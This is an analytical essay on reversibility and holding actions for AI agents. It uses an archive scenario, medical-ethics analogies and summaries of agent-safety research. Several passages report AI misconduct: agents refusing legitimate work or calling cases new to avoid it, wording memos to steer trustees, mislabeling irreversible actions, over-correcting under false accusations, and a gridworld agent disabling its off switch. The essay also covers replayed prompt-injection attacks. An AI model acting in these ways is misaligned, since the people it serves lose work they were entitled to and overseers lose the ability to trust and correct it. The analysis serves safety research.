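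Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio, the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They infer that an agent with ratio ρ that takes n steps should expect at least (1 - ρ) × n steps that are neither. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An archive agent with nineteen tools for reading and one for publishing has a ratio of 0.95, but it could still publish on the first night.

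In Zhai and colleagues' main experiment, a simulated user changed her mind halfway through a task, such as planning an event, and the agent had to adapt. One method went back only to the earliest step that conflicted with the new request and compensated from there. The results were about as good as those from starting over (3.07 against 3.17 on a five-point scale), and the method discarded only 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over. This is good evidence that correct labels are useful. But the tools were simulated and already labeled, so the experiment did not test whether an agent or its designers can label real tools correctly.

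### Searching for an inverse

Kang and colleagues' POLAR system searches for an undo path before each action that would change something. A human expert first records whether another tool exactly inverts each tool, inverts it under certain conditions, or only compensates for it, and whether the tool uses something up for good or has effects outside the system. POLAR then looks for a sequence of inverse steps, checks the conditions against the current database, and scores each step from 0 to 1. Steps that compensate lose part of their score, and irreversible ones get 0.

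The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step brings it to 0. In the tests, POLAR refused any action that scored below 0.8. Taking the minimum makes sense when a single step is irreversible, but it ignores how smaller losses add up. Ten steps that each score 0.85 still score 0.85 together, even though the agent may have to pay ten cancellation fees to reverse them.

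Kang and colleagues ran six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. On the airline tasks, POLAR raised the average score for four of the six models, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It helped in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and business. It did worst in the shop, where it often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers can legitimately ask for.

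Another of their results casts doubt on whether the search helps. They reran one airline test using only the exact-inverse relation. The airline's tools had no exact inverses, so POLAR refused nearly every change, yet the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. They concede that they haven't shown a benefit beyond cautious refusal. They also measured completed tasks rather than prevented harm, and POLAR never runs the inverse steps to check that they work.

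### Five classes and three requirements

Waghmare and Sufi ran some of the undo steps in *Can You Undo It?* (preprint, November 2026). They propose five classes, each with a default rule for how freely an agent may act. The archive examples here are not from the preprint.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default rule | In the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Read the deed of gift |
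| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Edit a private note after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Order scans that the library can cancel for a fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Seal the letters |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices | Never act alone | Publish the letters |

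The scheme puts all changes to access or availability in R3, even those that may look easy to undo, such as sealing the letters. By default, the agent would have to ask before it seals them, and nobody can answer before midnight. The scheme lets an organisation lower a tool's class if it records its reasons. A library that wants its agent to take holding actions in new cases should record that exception for sealing and suspending before such a case arises.

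Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever will undo the change, whether the agent or someone else, must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log might meet only the first requirement. The trustees need an ordinary archivist to be able to undo the step if the agent is no longer running, which the second requirement doesn't guarantee. A good hold should meet both that requirement and the trustees' need.

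Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI agents. Most of the tools (333) only read data. Of the 203 that change something, the registry puts 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. These classifications are draft judgements about a collection of tools, so they don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. His rating matched the registry for 75, was higher for 67 and lower for 6. The sample included all 31 tools in R1, and he agreed with that class for only one of them. The disagreements often concerned whether an outsider might see the change and who would have to do the recovery. If he is right, most tools that seem fully restorable are not. But Sufi is a co-author and was the only reviewer, and for 139 of the ratings he approved suggestions from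 an AI in batches, so neither set of labels is a reliable check on the other.

Tool makers' own descriptions also aren't enough to tell whether an action can be undone. The protocol lets makers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable marks, the marks implied a different class from the registry's.

### Replaying old runs

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. Their gate would have required approval before all 29, while a simpler rule requiring approval for every action that writes something would have caught 18.

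All 11 extra catches depend on one modelling choice. Once an agent has read any data, the gate treats opening a web page as a possible leak, because the request for the page can carry information out. If opening a page counts as ordinary reading, the gate catches 18, the same as the simpler rule. The choice is defensible, but the result is better evidence for treating page visits as possible leaks than for the five classes.

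The gate triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, only nine more than the simpler rule. Even so, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request. The replay also can't show what would have happened after a refusal, since the agent might have tried something else.

### When restoring the old state does harm

The most useful experiment in the paper concerns what happens when somebody else has been working in the meantime. An agent edits a text file after saving a copy, a colleague edits the file later, and then someone undoes the agent's change. The researchers compared three methods on four versions of the file:

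| Undo method | Nobody edited later | A colleague edited another paragraph | A colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the saved copy | Restores the file | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Put it back only if nothing else has changed | Restores the file | Leaves the file for a human | Leaves the file for a human |
| Merge the versions | Restores the file | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's | Leaves the file for a human |

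All four versions gave the same results. Restoring the saved copy returns the file to its exact earlier state, which satisfies the planning definition but deletes a colleague's paragraph. The same problem occurs in databases. When an agent had created a table and someone else had added a row, deleting the table returned the database to its original state but lost the row. When a colleague had made a change after the agent's, the standard undo command in Git, which programmers use to track versions of their files, removed the colleague's change from the recorded history and left the agent's in place.

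Once a hold in the archive lasts more than a day, restoring a saved record can erase changes other people have made since. Suppose the agent saves a copy of the letters' catalogue record on Monday and then marks the letters as sealed. On Wednesday an archivist adds a note that two of the letters are forgeries. If the trustees lift the seal the following Monday and the agent restores its saved copy, the note disappears. The agent should remove only its own change, and ask a human if that change overlaps with the archivist's.

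The same tool can also be reversible on one machine and not on another. When researchers reopened a closed browser tab, Chromium and Firefox recovered an unsaved draft in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered a draft in a richer editor. An agent therefore needs to know the browser and the page before it can rely on a label that says whether "close tab" is reversible.

These tests were small, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular weaknesses, so they don't show how often undo fails in practice. The edits were also made one after another, so the tests don't cover the harder case of two people writing at once. Still, even a few clear failures give an agent reason to test the undo step on a copy before relying on it.

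### Reversing a treatment or keeping an object treatable

Art conservators work on objects that they can never return to an earlier state. In 1987 the conservator Barbara Appelbaum distinguished between reversing a treatment and leaving an object treatable. If a conservator soaks resin into flaking paint, it may be impossible to remove all of it. But she can choose a resin that still lets later conservators clean the painting or treat it differently.

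Treatability fits the archive case better than reversal. Nobody can fully reverse even a good hold, because the heirs will already have spent a week worrying. Similarly, if the agent copies the letters from a failing disk to a new one and loses the original file dates, that loss is permanent and may annoy a historian, but the trustees can still publish, close or destroy the letters.

On the other hand, even a perfect reversal after a week would come too late for the scholar's press deadline.

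Before it acts, the agent should therefore check that the trustees could still choose each of their serious options on the day they expect to meet, and that someone other than the agent could carry it out. This takes more judgement than looking up an action's class, and the agent may overlook an option, such as lending the letters to another library. In Turner and colleagues' small simulated worlds, an agent that kept a handful of random goals within reach also avoided damage that nobody had told it to avoid. This is a reason to prefer the hold that changes least, even when every listed option would stay open.

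## What should an agent do when nothing can be undone?

In every version of the archive case so far, the agent has had a hold that works. Some emergencies offer none.

Acting and not acting can both be irreversible. An agent that sends a rescue helicopter into a storm may lose the crew, and one that keeps it on the ground may lose the climber. The same problem can arise when a court orders a company to produce documents by five o'clock and one of them may be confidential legal advice. Handing it over lets the other side read it, while withholding it may breach the order.

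In other cases, each available hold destroys a different option. If a flood soaks the letters, freezing them might stop the mould but crack their wax seals, while drying them slowly might save the seals but let the mould destroy the text. Or the only hold may permanently harm an outsider, as when the agent can save the donor's letters only by overwriting another family's photographs.

A hold can also be harmless but too short. If the agent can delay the routine only until Tuesday and the trustees meet on Friday, it will face the same choice on Tuesday unless it uses the delay to find an old ruling or reach a trustee who is authorized to act alone.

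### Publish tonight or lose the letters

Suppose the agent can't suspend the clean-up routine and can move files only to the library's public website. It must then publish the letters tonight or lose them. With the earlier payoffs (10 if the trustees would approve, -20 if they would not, and 0 for never publishing), publishing has an expected payoff of 30p - 20, where p is the probability that they would approve.

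| Rule | p = 0.8 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest expected value | Publish, worth 4 | Lose the letters, worth 0 |
| Choose the least bad worst case | Lose the letters, worth 0 | Lose the letters, worth 0 |
| When in doubt, do nothing | Lose the letters, worth 0 | Lose the letters, worth 0 |

Publishing at p = 0.6 is worth -2, so there the rules agree. At p = 0.8, the two cautious rules give up 4.

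Only the expected-value rule accounts for how likely the trustees are to approve. That is its main advantage, but also a weakness if the agent's estimate is poor. The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody can estimate them and one outcome would be a disaster. But an agent following it would delete the letters even if p were 0.99 and publication were worth 1,000.

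The worst-case rule also depends on how the outcomes are scored. Deletion looks safe here because the example scores it at 0. But if the box holds the letter that clears the gardener, destroying letters that the trustees would have published might count as -25. The worst case of deletion would then be worse than the worst case of publication, so an agent following the rule would publish, even if the chance of approval were one in a hundred. Under the do-nothing rule, the agent would still let the letters be deleted.

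### Can the agent trust its own 0.8?

The break-even point is still p = 2/3, so if the agent estimates p at 0.8 and that is more than about 13 percentage points too high, the expected-value rule gives the wrong answer.

Errors of that size are also common when AI models predict whether their own code will work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked each how likely its solutions were to work. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Asking several models didn't help much. When the three estimated their chances before starting, in 87% of cases they agreed on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

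These figures are about whether code works, so they don't show how well a model predicts what a board of trustees would decide. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence on language models' calibration as mixed. An agent shouldn't act on an unchecked probability estimate of 0.8 when a modest error in it would change the decision.

Engineers can correct estimates that are consistently too high. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.42 to 0.01. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but needs correction before anyone treats it as a probability. But the correction requires a record of similar estimates and how they turned out, which a novel case lacks.

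Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The models then rated 45% of failed solutions at least 70% likely to work, down from 72%. An archive agent could similarly look for reasons the trustees might refuse before it gives its estimate. The library could also require a p of at least 0.9 before the agent publishes in an emergency. If the agent's 0.8 was accurate, that margin loses 4, but the library would have accepted that loss in advance.

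### Doing harm and allowing it

The do-nothing rule has a moral argument behind it as well as a statistical one. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, even when the results are equally bad. According to *Intending to avoid the treatment burdens only*, many people around the world still hold that doctors may sometimes withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment but may never actively end a patient's life. If the agent publishes the letters, it exposes the donor's secrets itself, whereas doing nothing lets a routine that somebody at the library set up delete them.

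That argument is stronger for an agent without authority, since nobody has asked it to decide whose interests should give way. But the agent is also supposed to look after the collection, and a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown can't defend himself by saying he only allowed it. *The ethics of forgoing life-sustaining treatment* (Welie and ten Have, 2014) therefore distinguishes neglectful omission from passive acquiescence.

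The do-nothing rule also makes the result depend on how somebody happened to configure the software. If the routine were going to publish the letters at midnight instead of deleting them, an agent following the rule would let it publish them, even though nothing about the heirs, the scholar or the letters had changed.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this pattern. In one of their examples, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether to give it. In the second, he will go ahead unless somebody stops him, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second.

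Across 218 such pairs, eight models chose inaction in both versions 6% to 55% of the time. Gemini-2.0-flash had the lowest rate, but it chose action in both versions 23% of the time, which is just as inconsistent. Most of the models were small or old, and the researchers had selected scenarios that tended to provoke the effect. The average rate was about 17% in random samples from all their valid scenarios, compared with 30% in the selected set.

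Lee and colleagues call two refusals a bias. But an agent might also refuse twice because it thinks it has no authority to intervene in either case. The test can't distinguish that agent from one that merely finds inaction comfortable.

I don't think a library should apply one rule to every case. It can reasonably forbid its agent to publish private papers without approval, and accept that it will sometimes lose papers as a result. But it shouldn't make the agent wait for approval to act when there is a fire in a storeroom with somebody inside.

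### Treating a patient who cannot consent

Emergency doctors often face forced choices, such as when a patient arrives unconscious with no relative there and waiting for permission may kill her. In English law, the justification for treating her is necessity, although people often say that doctors presume her consent.

The General Medical Council regulates British doctors. Its guidance, *Decision making and consent*, allows them to give a patient treatment that is immediately necessary to save her life or prevent serious deterioration, if she lacks capacity and they can't find out her wishes. If several treatments would work, they should choose the one that least restricts her rights and freedoms, including her future choices. Once she recovers enough to understand, they must tell her what they did and why, and discuss what happens next.

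The American Medical Association's ethics code (AMA, 2022) similarly limits the exception to urgent decisions in which neither the patient nor a surrogate (someone entitled to decide for her) can take part. The physician must then inform one of them as soon as possible and get consent to continue treatment. For a child who arrives alone, *Consent for Emergency Medical Services for Children and Adolescents* describes staff giving urgent care while others try to find a parent. The emergency lets doctors begin treatment but doesn't give them authority over the rest of the decision.

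An agent could adopt the same limits, but it should be careful about the presumption behind them. Doctors can presume that most unconscious patients want to live. The archive agent has no similar reason to presume that a dead man would want strangers to read his letters, and his heirs have told the library that they object.

### When treatment counts as a holding action

Putting a patient on a ventilator buys time by keeping her alive while doctors learn more, but it preserves both options only if somebody is allowed to switch the ventilator off later.

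Suppose a good recovery is worth 10, survival in a condition the patient would find unacceptable is worth -10, and death is worth 0. With treatment, she has a 30% chance of a good recovery and a 70% chance of surviving in the unacceptable condition. If doctors can withdraw treatment once the outcome is clear, treating her is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, before subtracting any suffering in the meantime. If they can't, it is worth 0.3 × 10 - 0.7 × 10 = -4. The first night's treatment is the same in both cases, but it is a holding action only if the doctors can withdraw it later.

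Graham (2020), in *Burying our mistakes*, bases a policy for severe brain injury on this point. Doctors often withdraw treatment within 72 hours, before they can predict the outcome well. Graham cites an estimate that 26% of patients whose treatment was withdrawn that early would otherwise have survived, and that 64% of those survivors would have recovered well. He wants doctors to treat aggressively at first and withdraw treatment later if the patient clearly won't reach a condition she would accept.

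Early treatment closes what doctors call the "window of opportunity" to let a patient die by withdrawing her ventilator. Soon after the injury, she may die quickly without it. Once she is stable and breathing alone, switching it off no longer brings about her death, and her family may have to wait for an infection that doctors can leave untreated. Graham proposes letting families refuse artificial feeding as well, which keeps a version of the earlier option open for longer.

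Withdrawing treatment early also destroys the evidence that might show it was a mistake. If doctors stop treating patients who fail a certain test, those patients die and the test looks accurate. Likewise, an agent that always lets disputed files be deleted will never learn how often its trustees would have kept them.

Welie and ten Have are more sceptical of the instinct to treat, and argue that forgoing treatment is usually morally safer once the chance of real benefit is small relative to the odds of harm. Graham concedes that some patients wouldn't accept even a short period of severe disability for a better chance of recovery.

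Ethicists have long disputed whether withdrawing treatment is morally equivalent to withholding it. *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test* (Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu, 2019) defends equivalence, the view that if doctors may withhold a treatment, they may also withdraw it, other things being equal. The paper describes a premature baby, Paula, whose parents have too little time to think before her birth and ask doctors to do everything possible. A week later, with her prognosis unchanged, they ask the doctors to stop. The doctors would have agreed to withhold treatment at birth but refuse to withdraw it now, so an emergency measure has become permanent.

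Lars Ursin argues that withdrawing treatment is an act rather than an omission, that patients build plans around a treatment, and that starting it creates a responsibility. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that most legal systems treat withdrawal as an omission, that an unconscious patient has made no such plans, and that Theo, another child in their examples, was his doctors' patient before treatment began. They accept exceptions where other things aren't equal, such as when stopping would require surgery to remove an implant against the patient's will.

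The equivalence view seems right about Paula, since the treatment has changed neither her prospects nor her parents' values. But Graham's policy depends only on withdrawal being permissible and on doctors actually doing it, not on full equivalence. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that doctors who expect to find stopping hard may refuse to start, denying a trial of treatment to patients who would have benefited from it.

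Doctors' views on withdrawing life-sustaining treatment vary. *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Ahlerup, Malmgren and colleagues, 2026) found that 89% of respondents saw no ethical difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment, but only 55 of 360 physicians answered the survey. By contrast, the *Israeli Position Paper* reports that an Israeli commission on rationing care during the COVID-19 pandemic split about equally over disconnecting patients with little chance of survival from ventilators.

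The same question arises in the ordinary archive case, where the agent can suspend the routine. The trustees might have been content to let a routine delete the letters unnoticed, but be unwilling to order their destruction once the box is in front of them. The hold would then favour the scholar, even though the trustees could still have the letters destroyed. The agent can't remove that reluctance, but it can tell the trustees that the letters would already be gone if it hadn't suspended the routine.

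### Partial remedies

When every available hold rules out some option, the agent can look for the one that rules out the least. If it can remove names before midnight, a redacted release protects some of the people in the letters and still allows a full release later. But the heirs wanted nobody to read the letters, and a redacted release violates that wish just as a full one does.

The agent can also act on only part of the matter, for example by publishing only the letters about the weather and the garden. This works if the parts can be separated and somebody has a use for them, but a selection can mislead. Graham criticises a similar compromise in medicine, in which doctors continue a patient's current treatment but add nothing new, because it may comfort the family without restoring the patient or letting her die comfortably.

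An agent has some authority for what it does if it follows a default that humans set beforehand. England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets adults refuse specified treatments in advance, for a time when they can no longer decide. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, they need a signed and witnessed document stating that the refusal applies even if their life is at risk. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Advance Decisions* (2026) warns that if people get the procedure wrong, a court may override what seem to be clear and strongly held views.

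Under the Act, an earlier refusal of treatment doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the patient didn't anticipate the present circumstances and would have decided differently if she had. Doctors may continue life-sustaining treatment while someone seeks a court ruling on a disputed refusal.

That provision creates a legal hold, and *Re AB* (Poole, 2025), a Court of Protection judgment, shows how badly such a hold can go wrong. AB suffered severe brain damage in May 2024, about a month after he had apparently signed a living will refusing life-prolonging treatment in such a condition. Nobody gave the document to his doctors until late August. His family disputed its authenticity, the hospital trust wrongly recorded that he had regained consciousness, and nobody raised the refusal with the court as a concern until January 2025. In June 2025, Poole found the refusal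 valid and applicable, subject to whether AB had really made it. By then AB had received the treatment for over a year.

Poole wrote that permission to treat while a court decides "is not a reason to delay seeking a decision". He contrasted the delay with a 2021 case in which doctors went to an out-of-hours judge and had a ruling within hours of learning about a refusal. A library could likewise keep one trustee on call. If the trustee answered in time, the agent could get a ruling in some cases where it would otherwise have to choose alone.

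The most reliable remedies have to be in place before the emergency. If the library had kept a backup, it could have reversed the midnight deletion. But every copy can leak, and a backup that the library can't erase prevents the heirs from choosing to have everything destroyed.

In escrow, an independent party keeps something under agreed instructions, so neither the agent nor the people in dispute control it. A solicitor could keep an encrypted copy of the letters and release or destroy it when the trustees rule. This fails if the solicitor loses the key, gives in to pressure, or never receives a ruling.

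A staged release, which releases something to a few people first, suits a software update because engineers can withdraw it if the first hundred users report a fault. It works less well for secrets, since one reader can photograph a letter and pass it on.

A cooling-off period delays the final step. If the clean-up routine moved files to a recoverable folder for 30 days before erasing them, the trustees could meet in time. But that delay would not help a climber in a storm, and it would prolong the harm to anyone whose stolen medical records were in the folder.

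Barilan (2015) explains in *Rethinking the withholding/withdrawing distinction* that a 2005 Israeli law forbids doctors to actively disconnect continuous life support, but lets patients decline the next session of an intermittent treatment such as dialysis. Legislators therefore proposed ventilators with timers. Staff would reset the timer regularly, but if the patient no longer wanted treatment, they could let it run out and the machine would stop.

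A timer lets a ventilator serve as a hold under a law that would otherwise make the choice to use it irreversible. But engineers design ventilators not to stop by accident, and a machine that stops unless somebody resets it endangers every patient who wants to live. Barilan points out that hospitals already used portable ventilators that ran on oxygen tanks, and staff could have declined to change the tank. He reports that the legislators' committee never discussed these ventilators.

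## How can a demand for reversibility be gamed?

The proposed ventilator timer gets round a rule to produce a result the legislators wanted. If a library tells its agent to take only reversible steps, the agent may get round that rule in a similar way but produce a result nobody wanted.

Reversibility is a proxy. The library wants the trustees' later choice to be as free as it was before the agent acted. Every serious option should still be open and take about as much money and effort as before, with no new pressure for or against any of them. That is hard to check, whereas anyone can check whether a file can be put back where it was. The two standards usually agree, so the proxy is useful, but they can differ in at least seven ways.

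### An undo that nobody will pay for

An action can be exactly reversible in principle but too expensive to reverse. Suppose the agent protects the letters by moving them to a deep-storage service that charges £9,000 to retrieve a file. An archivist can order the retrieval at any time, and the letters would come back unchanged, but the library has only £4,000 to spend on the collection this year. The trustees could have published the letters for almost nothing on the first night, and now they can't afford to.

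This step will pass a check that only tests whether an inverse exists. Zhai and colleagues point out that a better model or prompt can't reduce the cost of undoing an action, because the cost comes from the tools. Someone has to change the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function or moving irreversible steps to the end of the job. A library would have to pick a storage service with cheap retrieval before the agent needed one.

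Effects that fade when people stop producing them are safer than effects that somebody has to work to reverse. When MichaelA looked for examples of people actively undoing their influence on a public debate, each one either seemed unlikely to achieve much or required odd or misleading behaviour. A seal is the second kind of effect, because it lasts until somebody lifts it, unless the library gives it an expiry date.

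### Fifty small holds

If each hold has a 1% chance of some lasting effect, such as a leak or a lost file date, the chance that 50 holds produce at least one is:

1 - 0.99^50 = 39.5%

To keep that chance below 5%, the library would need to limit the risk of each hold to about 0.1%, assuming the risks are independent. If they all come from one faulty sealing tool, the chance of any damage stays at 1%, but the fault would damage all 50 collections at once.

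An agent that checks one action at a time misses the 39.5% cumulative risk. It can also split a large change into small ones, deliberately or not. Suppose it gives one more member of staff access to the sealed letters each day. Each step looks reversible because the agent can withdraw the permission, but after forty days forty people know what the letters say. If the agent compares each day only with the day before, the change always looks small. The library should compare the current state with the state on the first night, and keep a running total of the risk.

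### When people build on the hold

The trustees can lift a seal in a second, but by the time they do, other people may have made decisions that depend on it. Suppose the board keeps adjourning and the seal lasts four months. The heirs think the matter is closed and let the deadline for a court application pass. The scholar gives up on the letters and signs a contract for a different book. The file hasn't changed, but publishing it now would hurt the heirs more and help the scholar less than it would have on the first night.

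People adapt to software agents. Some users of Electric Elves, for example, began arriving early for meetings, a harmless change that nobody planned. An agent that favoured closure could exploit this tendency by telling the heirs that the letters "are now safe" without mentioning that the trustees may still publish them. Every notice about a hold should therefore state that the hold is provisional and list what the trustees could decide, though this won't stop people relying on a hold that lasts for months.

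### The seal becomes the status quo

After a week, keeping the letters sealed may seem normal, and publishing or destroying them may seem to need a special reason. The trustees can still choose any option, but the hold has given an advantage to those who want the letters kept sealed.

The closest evidence comes from research on defaults, which are options that take effect unless somebody chooses otherwise. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people and compared those who had to opt in with those who had to opt out. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points in the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice. The results varied a lot, with a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, no clear effect in ten, and a backfire in two. The effect was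 stronger when people took the default to be the status quo or a recommendation, and a seal applied by the library's own agent could easily look like both.

Averages like this can be too high if researchers don't publish their failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, though they advise caution because the results varied so much.

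Later work on nudges, the wider family of techniques for steering choices without forbidding any, is much less favourable. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected a large collection of nudge studies, and the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 using only the most precise result from each study. They called the evidence on that category undecided. None of these figures is for defaults alone.

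The correction is also in dispute. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero average depends on assuming that the true effects follow a bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative results. The data would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. Using a method without the bell-curve assumption, Replication Index puts the average positive effect at 0.37, with a range of 0.14 to 0.60. But this leaves out the negative results, so it shows only how strong nudges are when they work in the expected direction. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues accept that the variation between studies is an important issue, and their original paper allows that some nudges may work.

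The 27 points are therefore a poor forecast of how trustees would vote. People filling in a form aren't much like a board that spends an hour on one explicit question, and these studies didn't test holds by AI agents. But to illustrate an effect of that size, suppose the seal leads the trustees to refuse 27% of the publications they would otherwise have approved, and changes nothing else. With the archive's payoffs, the hold is then worth 0.8 × 10 × 0.73, or about 5.8, compared with 8 for a perfect ruling and 4 for publishing at once. The hold is still better than the agent's own guess, but the trustees refuse some publications only because of the form the hold took.

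An agent with a preference could game a demand for reversibility by choosing the reversible hold that most resembles the outcome it wants. One remedy is to have the trustees pick from a list in which no option counts as the current arrangement, which researchers call an active choice.

### An agent that labels its own actions

When the agent decides which of its actions count as reversible, the rule works only if those labels are accurate. Suppose it sends the letters to a mailing list of outside advisers and records the step as reversible because it can delete the message from the library's server. But twelve advisers have already downloaded the attachment, and deleting the message won't remove their copies.

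Labels can be wrong without bad intent. In Waghmare and Sufi's review of tool ratings, one suggested rating put a browser search tool in the "no effect" class because an option that writes a file had been overlooked. Under the protocol these tools use, a tool's own marks should not be trusted unless the source is trustworthy. When the marks and the researchers' registry disagreed, the marks were more cautious in 85 cases and less cautious in 33.

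An agent's account of its work can also change under pressure. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examined agents that had done something correctly and were then falsely accused of a mistake. Some confessed and over-corrected, damaging work that had been right, so an undo can be the harmful step. The researchers added a gate that blocked rollbacks and deletions until the agent cited checkable evidence or a user confirmed a second time. Across two models, this cut over-correction by about 72%. A written rule requiring the same kind of evidence prevented more of the false confessions but slightly less of the over-correction. The gate's advantage is that it controls the action, whatever the agent believes or claims.

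Similarly, Kang and colleagues keep labels drafted by a language model out of their POLAR system until someone has approved them. But in another of POLAR's modes, the check can easily become a formality. When POLAR finds no way to undo an action, it searches the user's recent messages for a word of consent and allows the action if it finds one. A trustee who had just written "yes, Tuesday suits me" might unknowingly approve a deletion. Kang and colleagues report no comparative results for that mode.

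### Novelty as an excuse

When an agent calls a case new, it shifts work to the trustees. Suppose the trustees have already ruled that the library may publish private letters once someone has removed every reference to living people. A new box arrives with 3,000 letters in difficult handwriting. The agent can spend days applying the rule, or it can declare that the handwriting raises new questions, seal the box and send a short memo. The seal is reversible, and the agent looks careful in the log.

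An agent could learn to refuse changes through ordinary training if the score rewards refusals. In Kang and colleagues' airline tests, refusing nearly every change scored about as well as using the full POLAR system. The full system raised the scores of the four weakest models and lowered those of the two strongest. This may be because it stops weak agents from making mistakes but blocks useful work by capable ones. Kang and colleagues caution that part of this pattern is automatic, because a model's starting score is used to measure both its strength and its gain. Even so, training a weak agent on such a score might teach it to refuse.

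The agent can also influence the answer by how it words the question and which options it leaves out. "Should the library expose a dead man's secrets?" and "Should the library go on withholding historical evidence?" describe the same decision. If the memo lists only full publication, destruction and a fifty-year closure, closure looks like the moderate choice, and the trustees may never think of a redacted edition. If the library scores the agent on how often the trustees accept its recommendation, persuasive wording will raise the score without improving any decision. It would help to let the heirs and the scholar each add a statement, and to have an archivist check a sample of the cases the agent calls new.

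### Keeping options open at other people's expense

An agent with more storage, permissions and control can keep more options open. If the archive agent is told to let nothing become irreversible, it might copy every file the library owns, spend next year's budget on disks, and withdraw the staff's right to delete anything. All of this could be undone, but meanwhile the archivists couldn't do their jobs, and donors couldn't have their files erased.

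Researchers have seen small versions of this in gridworlds, such as the agent that took the sushi dish away from the hungry customer. In another test from the same 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues let an agent disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before the agent reached its goal. The agent disabled the switch when they penalised it only for losing options, compared with a world where it had never acted. Penalising gains in options as well prevented this, but can also discourage useful changes.

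*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines this fault, which it calls interference. The agent in the paper gets an extra reward for remaining able to do some unknown later task. Suppose its present task gives no reward. The agent then has an incentive to interfere if it can expect more total extra reward from any course of action than from the default one, such as doing nothing.

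Their smallest example has two states. By default the world moves from the first state to the second and can't go back, as when the letters exist tonight and are gone tomorrow. Write F₀ for the chance that the later task requires the first state, F₁ for the chance that it requires the second, and γ for the discount on later rewards. The agent gains by blocking the change whenever:

F₀ > (1 - γ) × F₁

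With γ = 0.99, the agent will interfere unless tasks needing the second state are at least a hundred times as likely as tasks needing the first. Almost any concern for future options is therefore enough to make it interfere. With the letters, the agent does what the library wants, but the same inequality also leads it to take away the customer's dinner.

Their fix gives the agent credit for a future task only if an imaginary agent that had followed the default course could also complete it. They prove that, in worlds without randomness, this removes the incentive to interfere. In the sushi test, interference fell from once per run to never with exact calculations, and from 0.64 to 0.05 times per run with a learned approximation. Like other comparisons with doing nothing, the fix would remove the archive agent's reason to save the letters.

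The 2020 paper also tested a plain reversibility reward, given to the agent for staying able to return to the starting state. In one puzzle, the agent had to collect coins and could reach them faster by pushing boxes into places from which it could never retrieve them. Collected coins vanish for good, so the agent lost its whole reversibility reward by collecting one and had no reason to avoid trapping the boxes as well. With three boxes, it caused three side effects per run, as many as an agent with no safeguard. The learned version of the future-task method caused about one.

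### Three baselines and their faults

Researchers have found a fault in each of the three baselines they use most often in impact measures. The archive examples are analogies, not results.

| Baseline | What the test agent did | A similar fault in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Took the sushi from the customer | Rescues files that the library promised to erase |
| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | Saved a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back | Suspends the routine, reports a successful hold, then lets the routine run |
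| What would happen if the agent did nothing for this one step | Leaves a door open, so that the wind breaks a vase | Opens a public folder to move a file and doesn't close it |

Putting the vase back is called offsetting. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. Comparing one step at a time fixes this because the agent incurs the penalty for each change only once.

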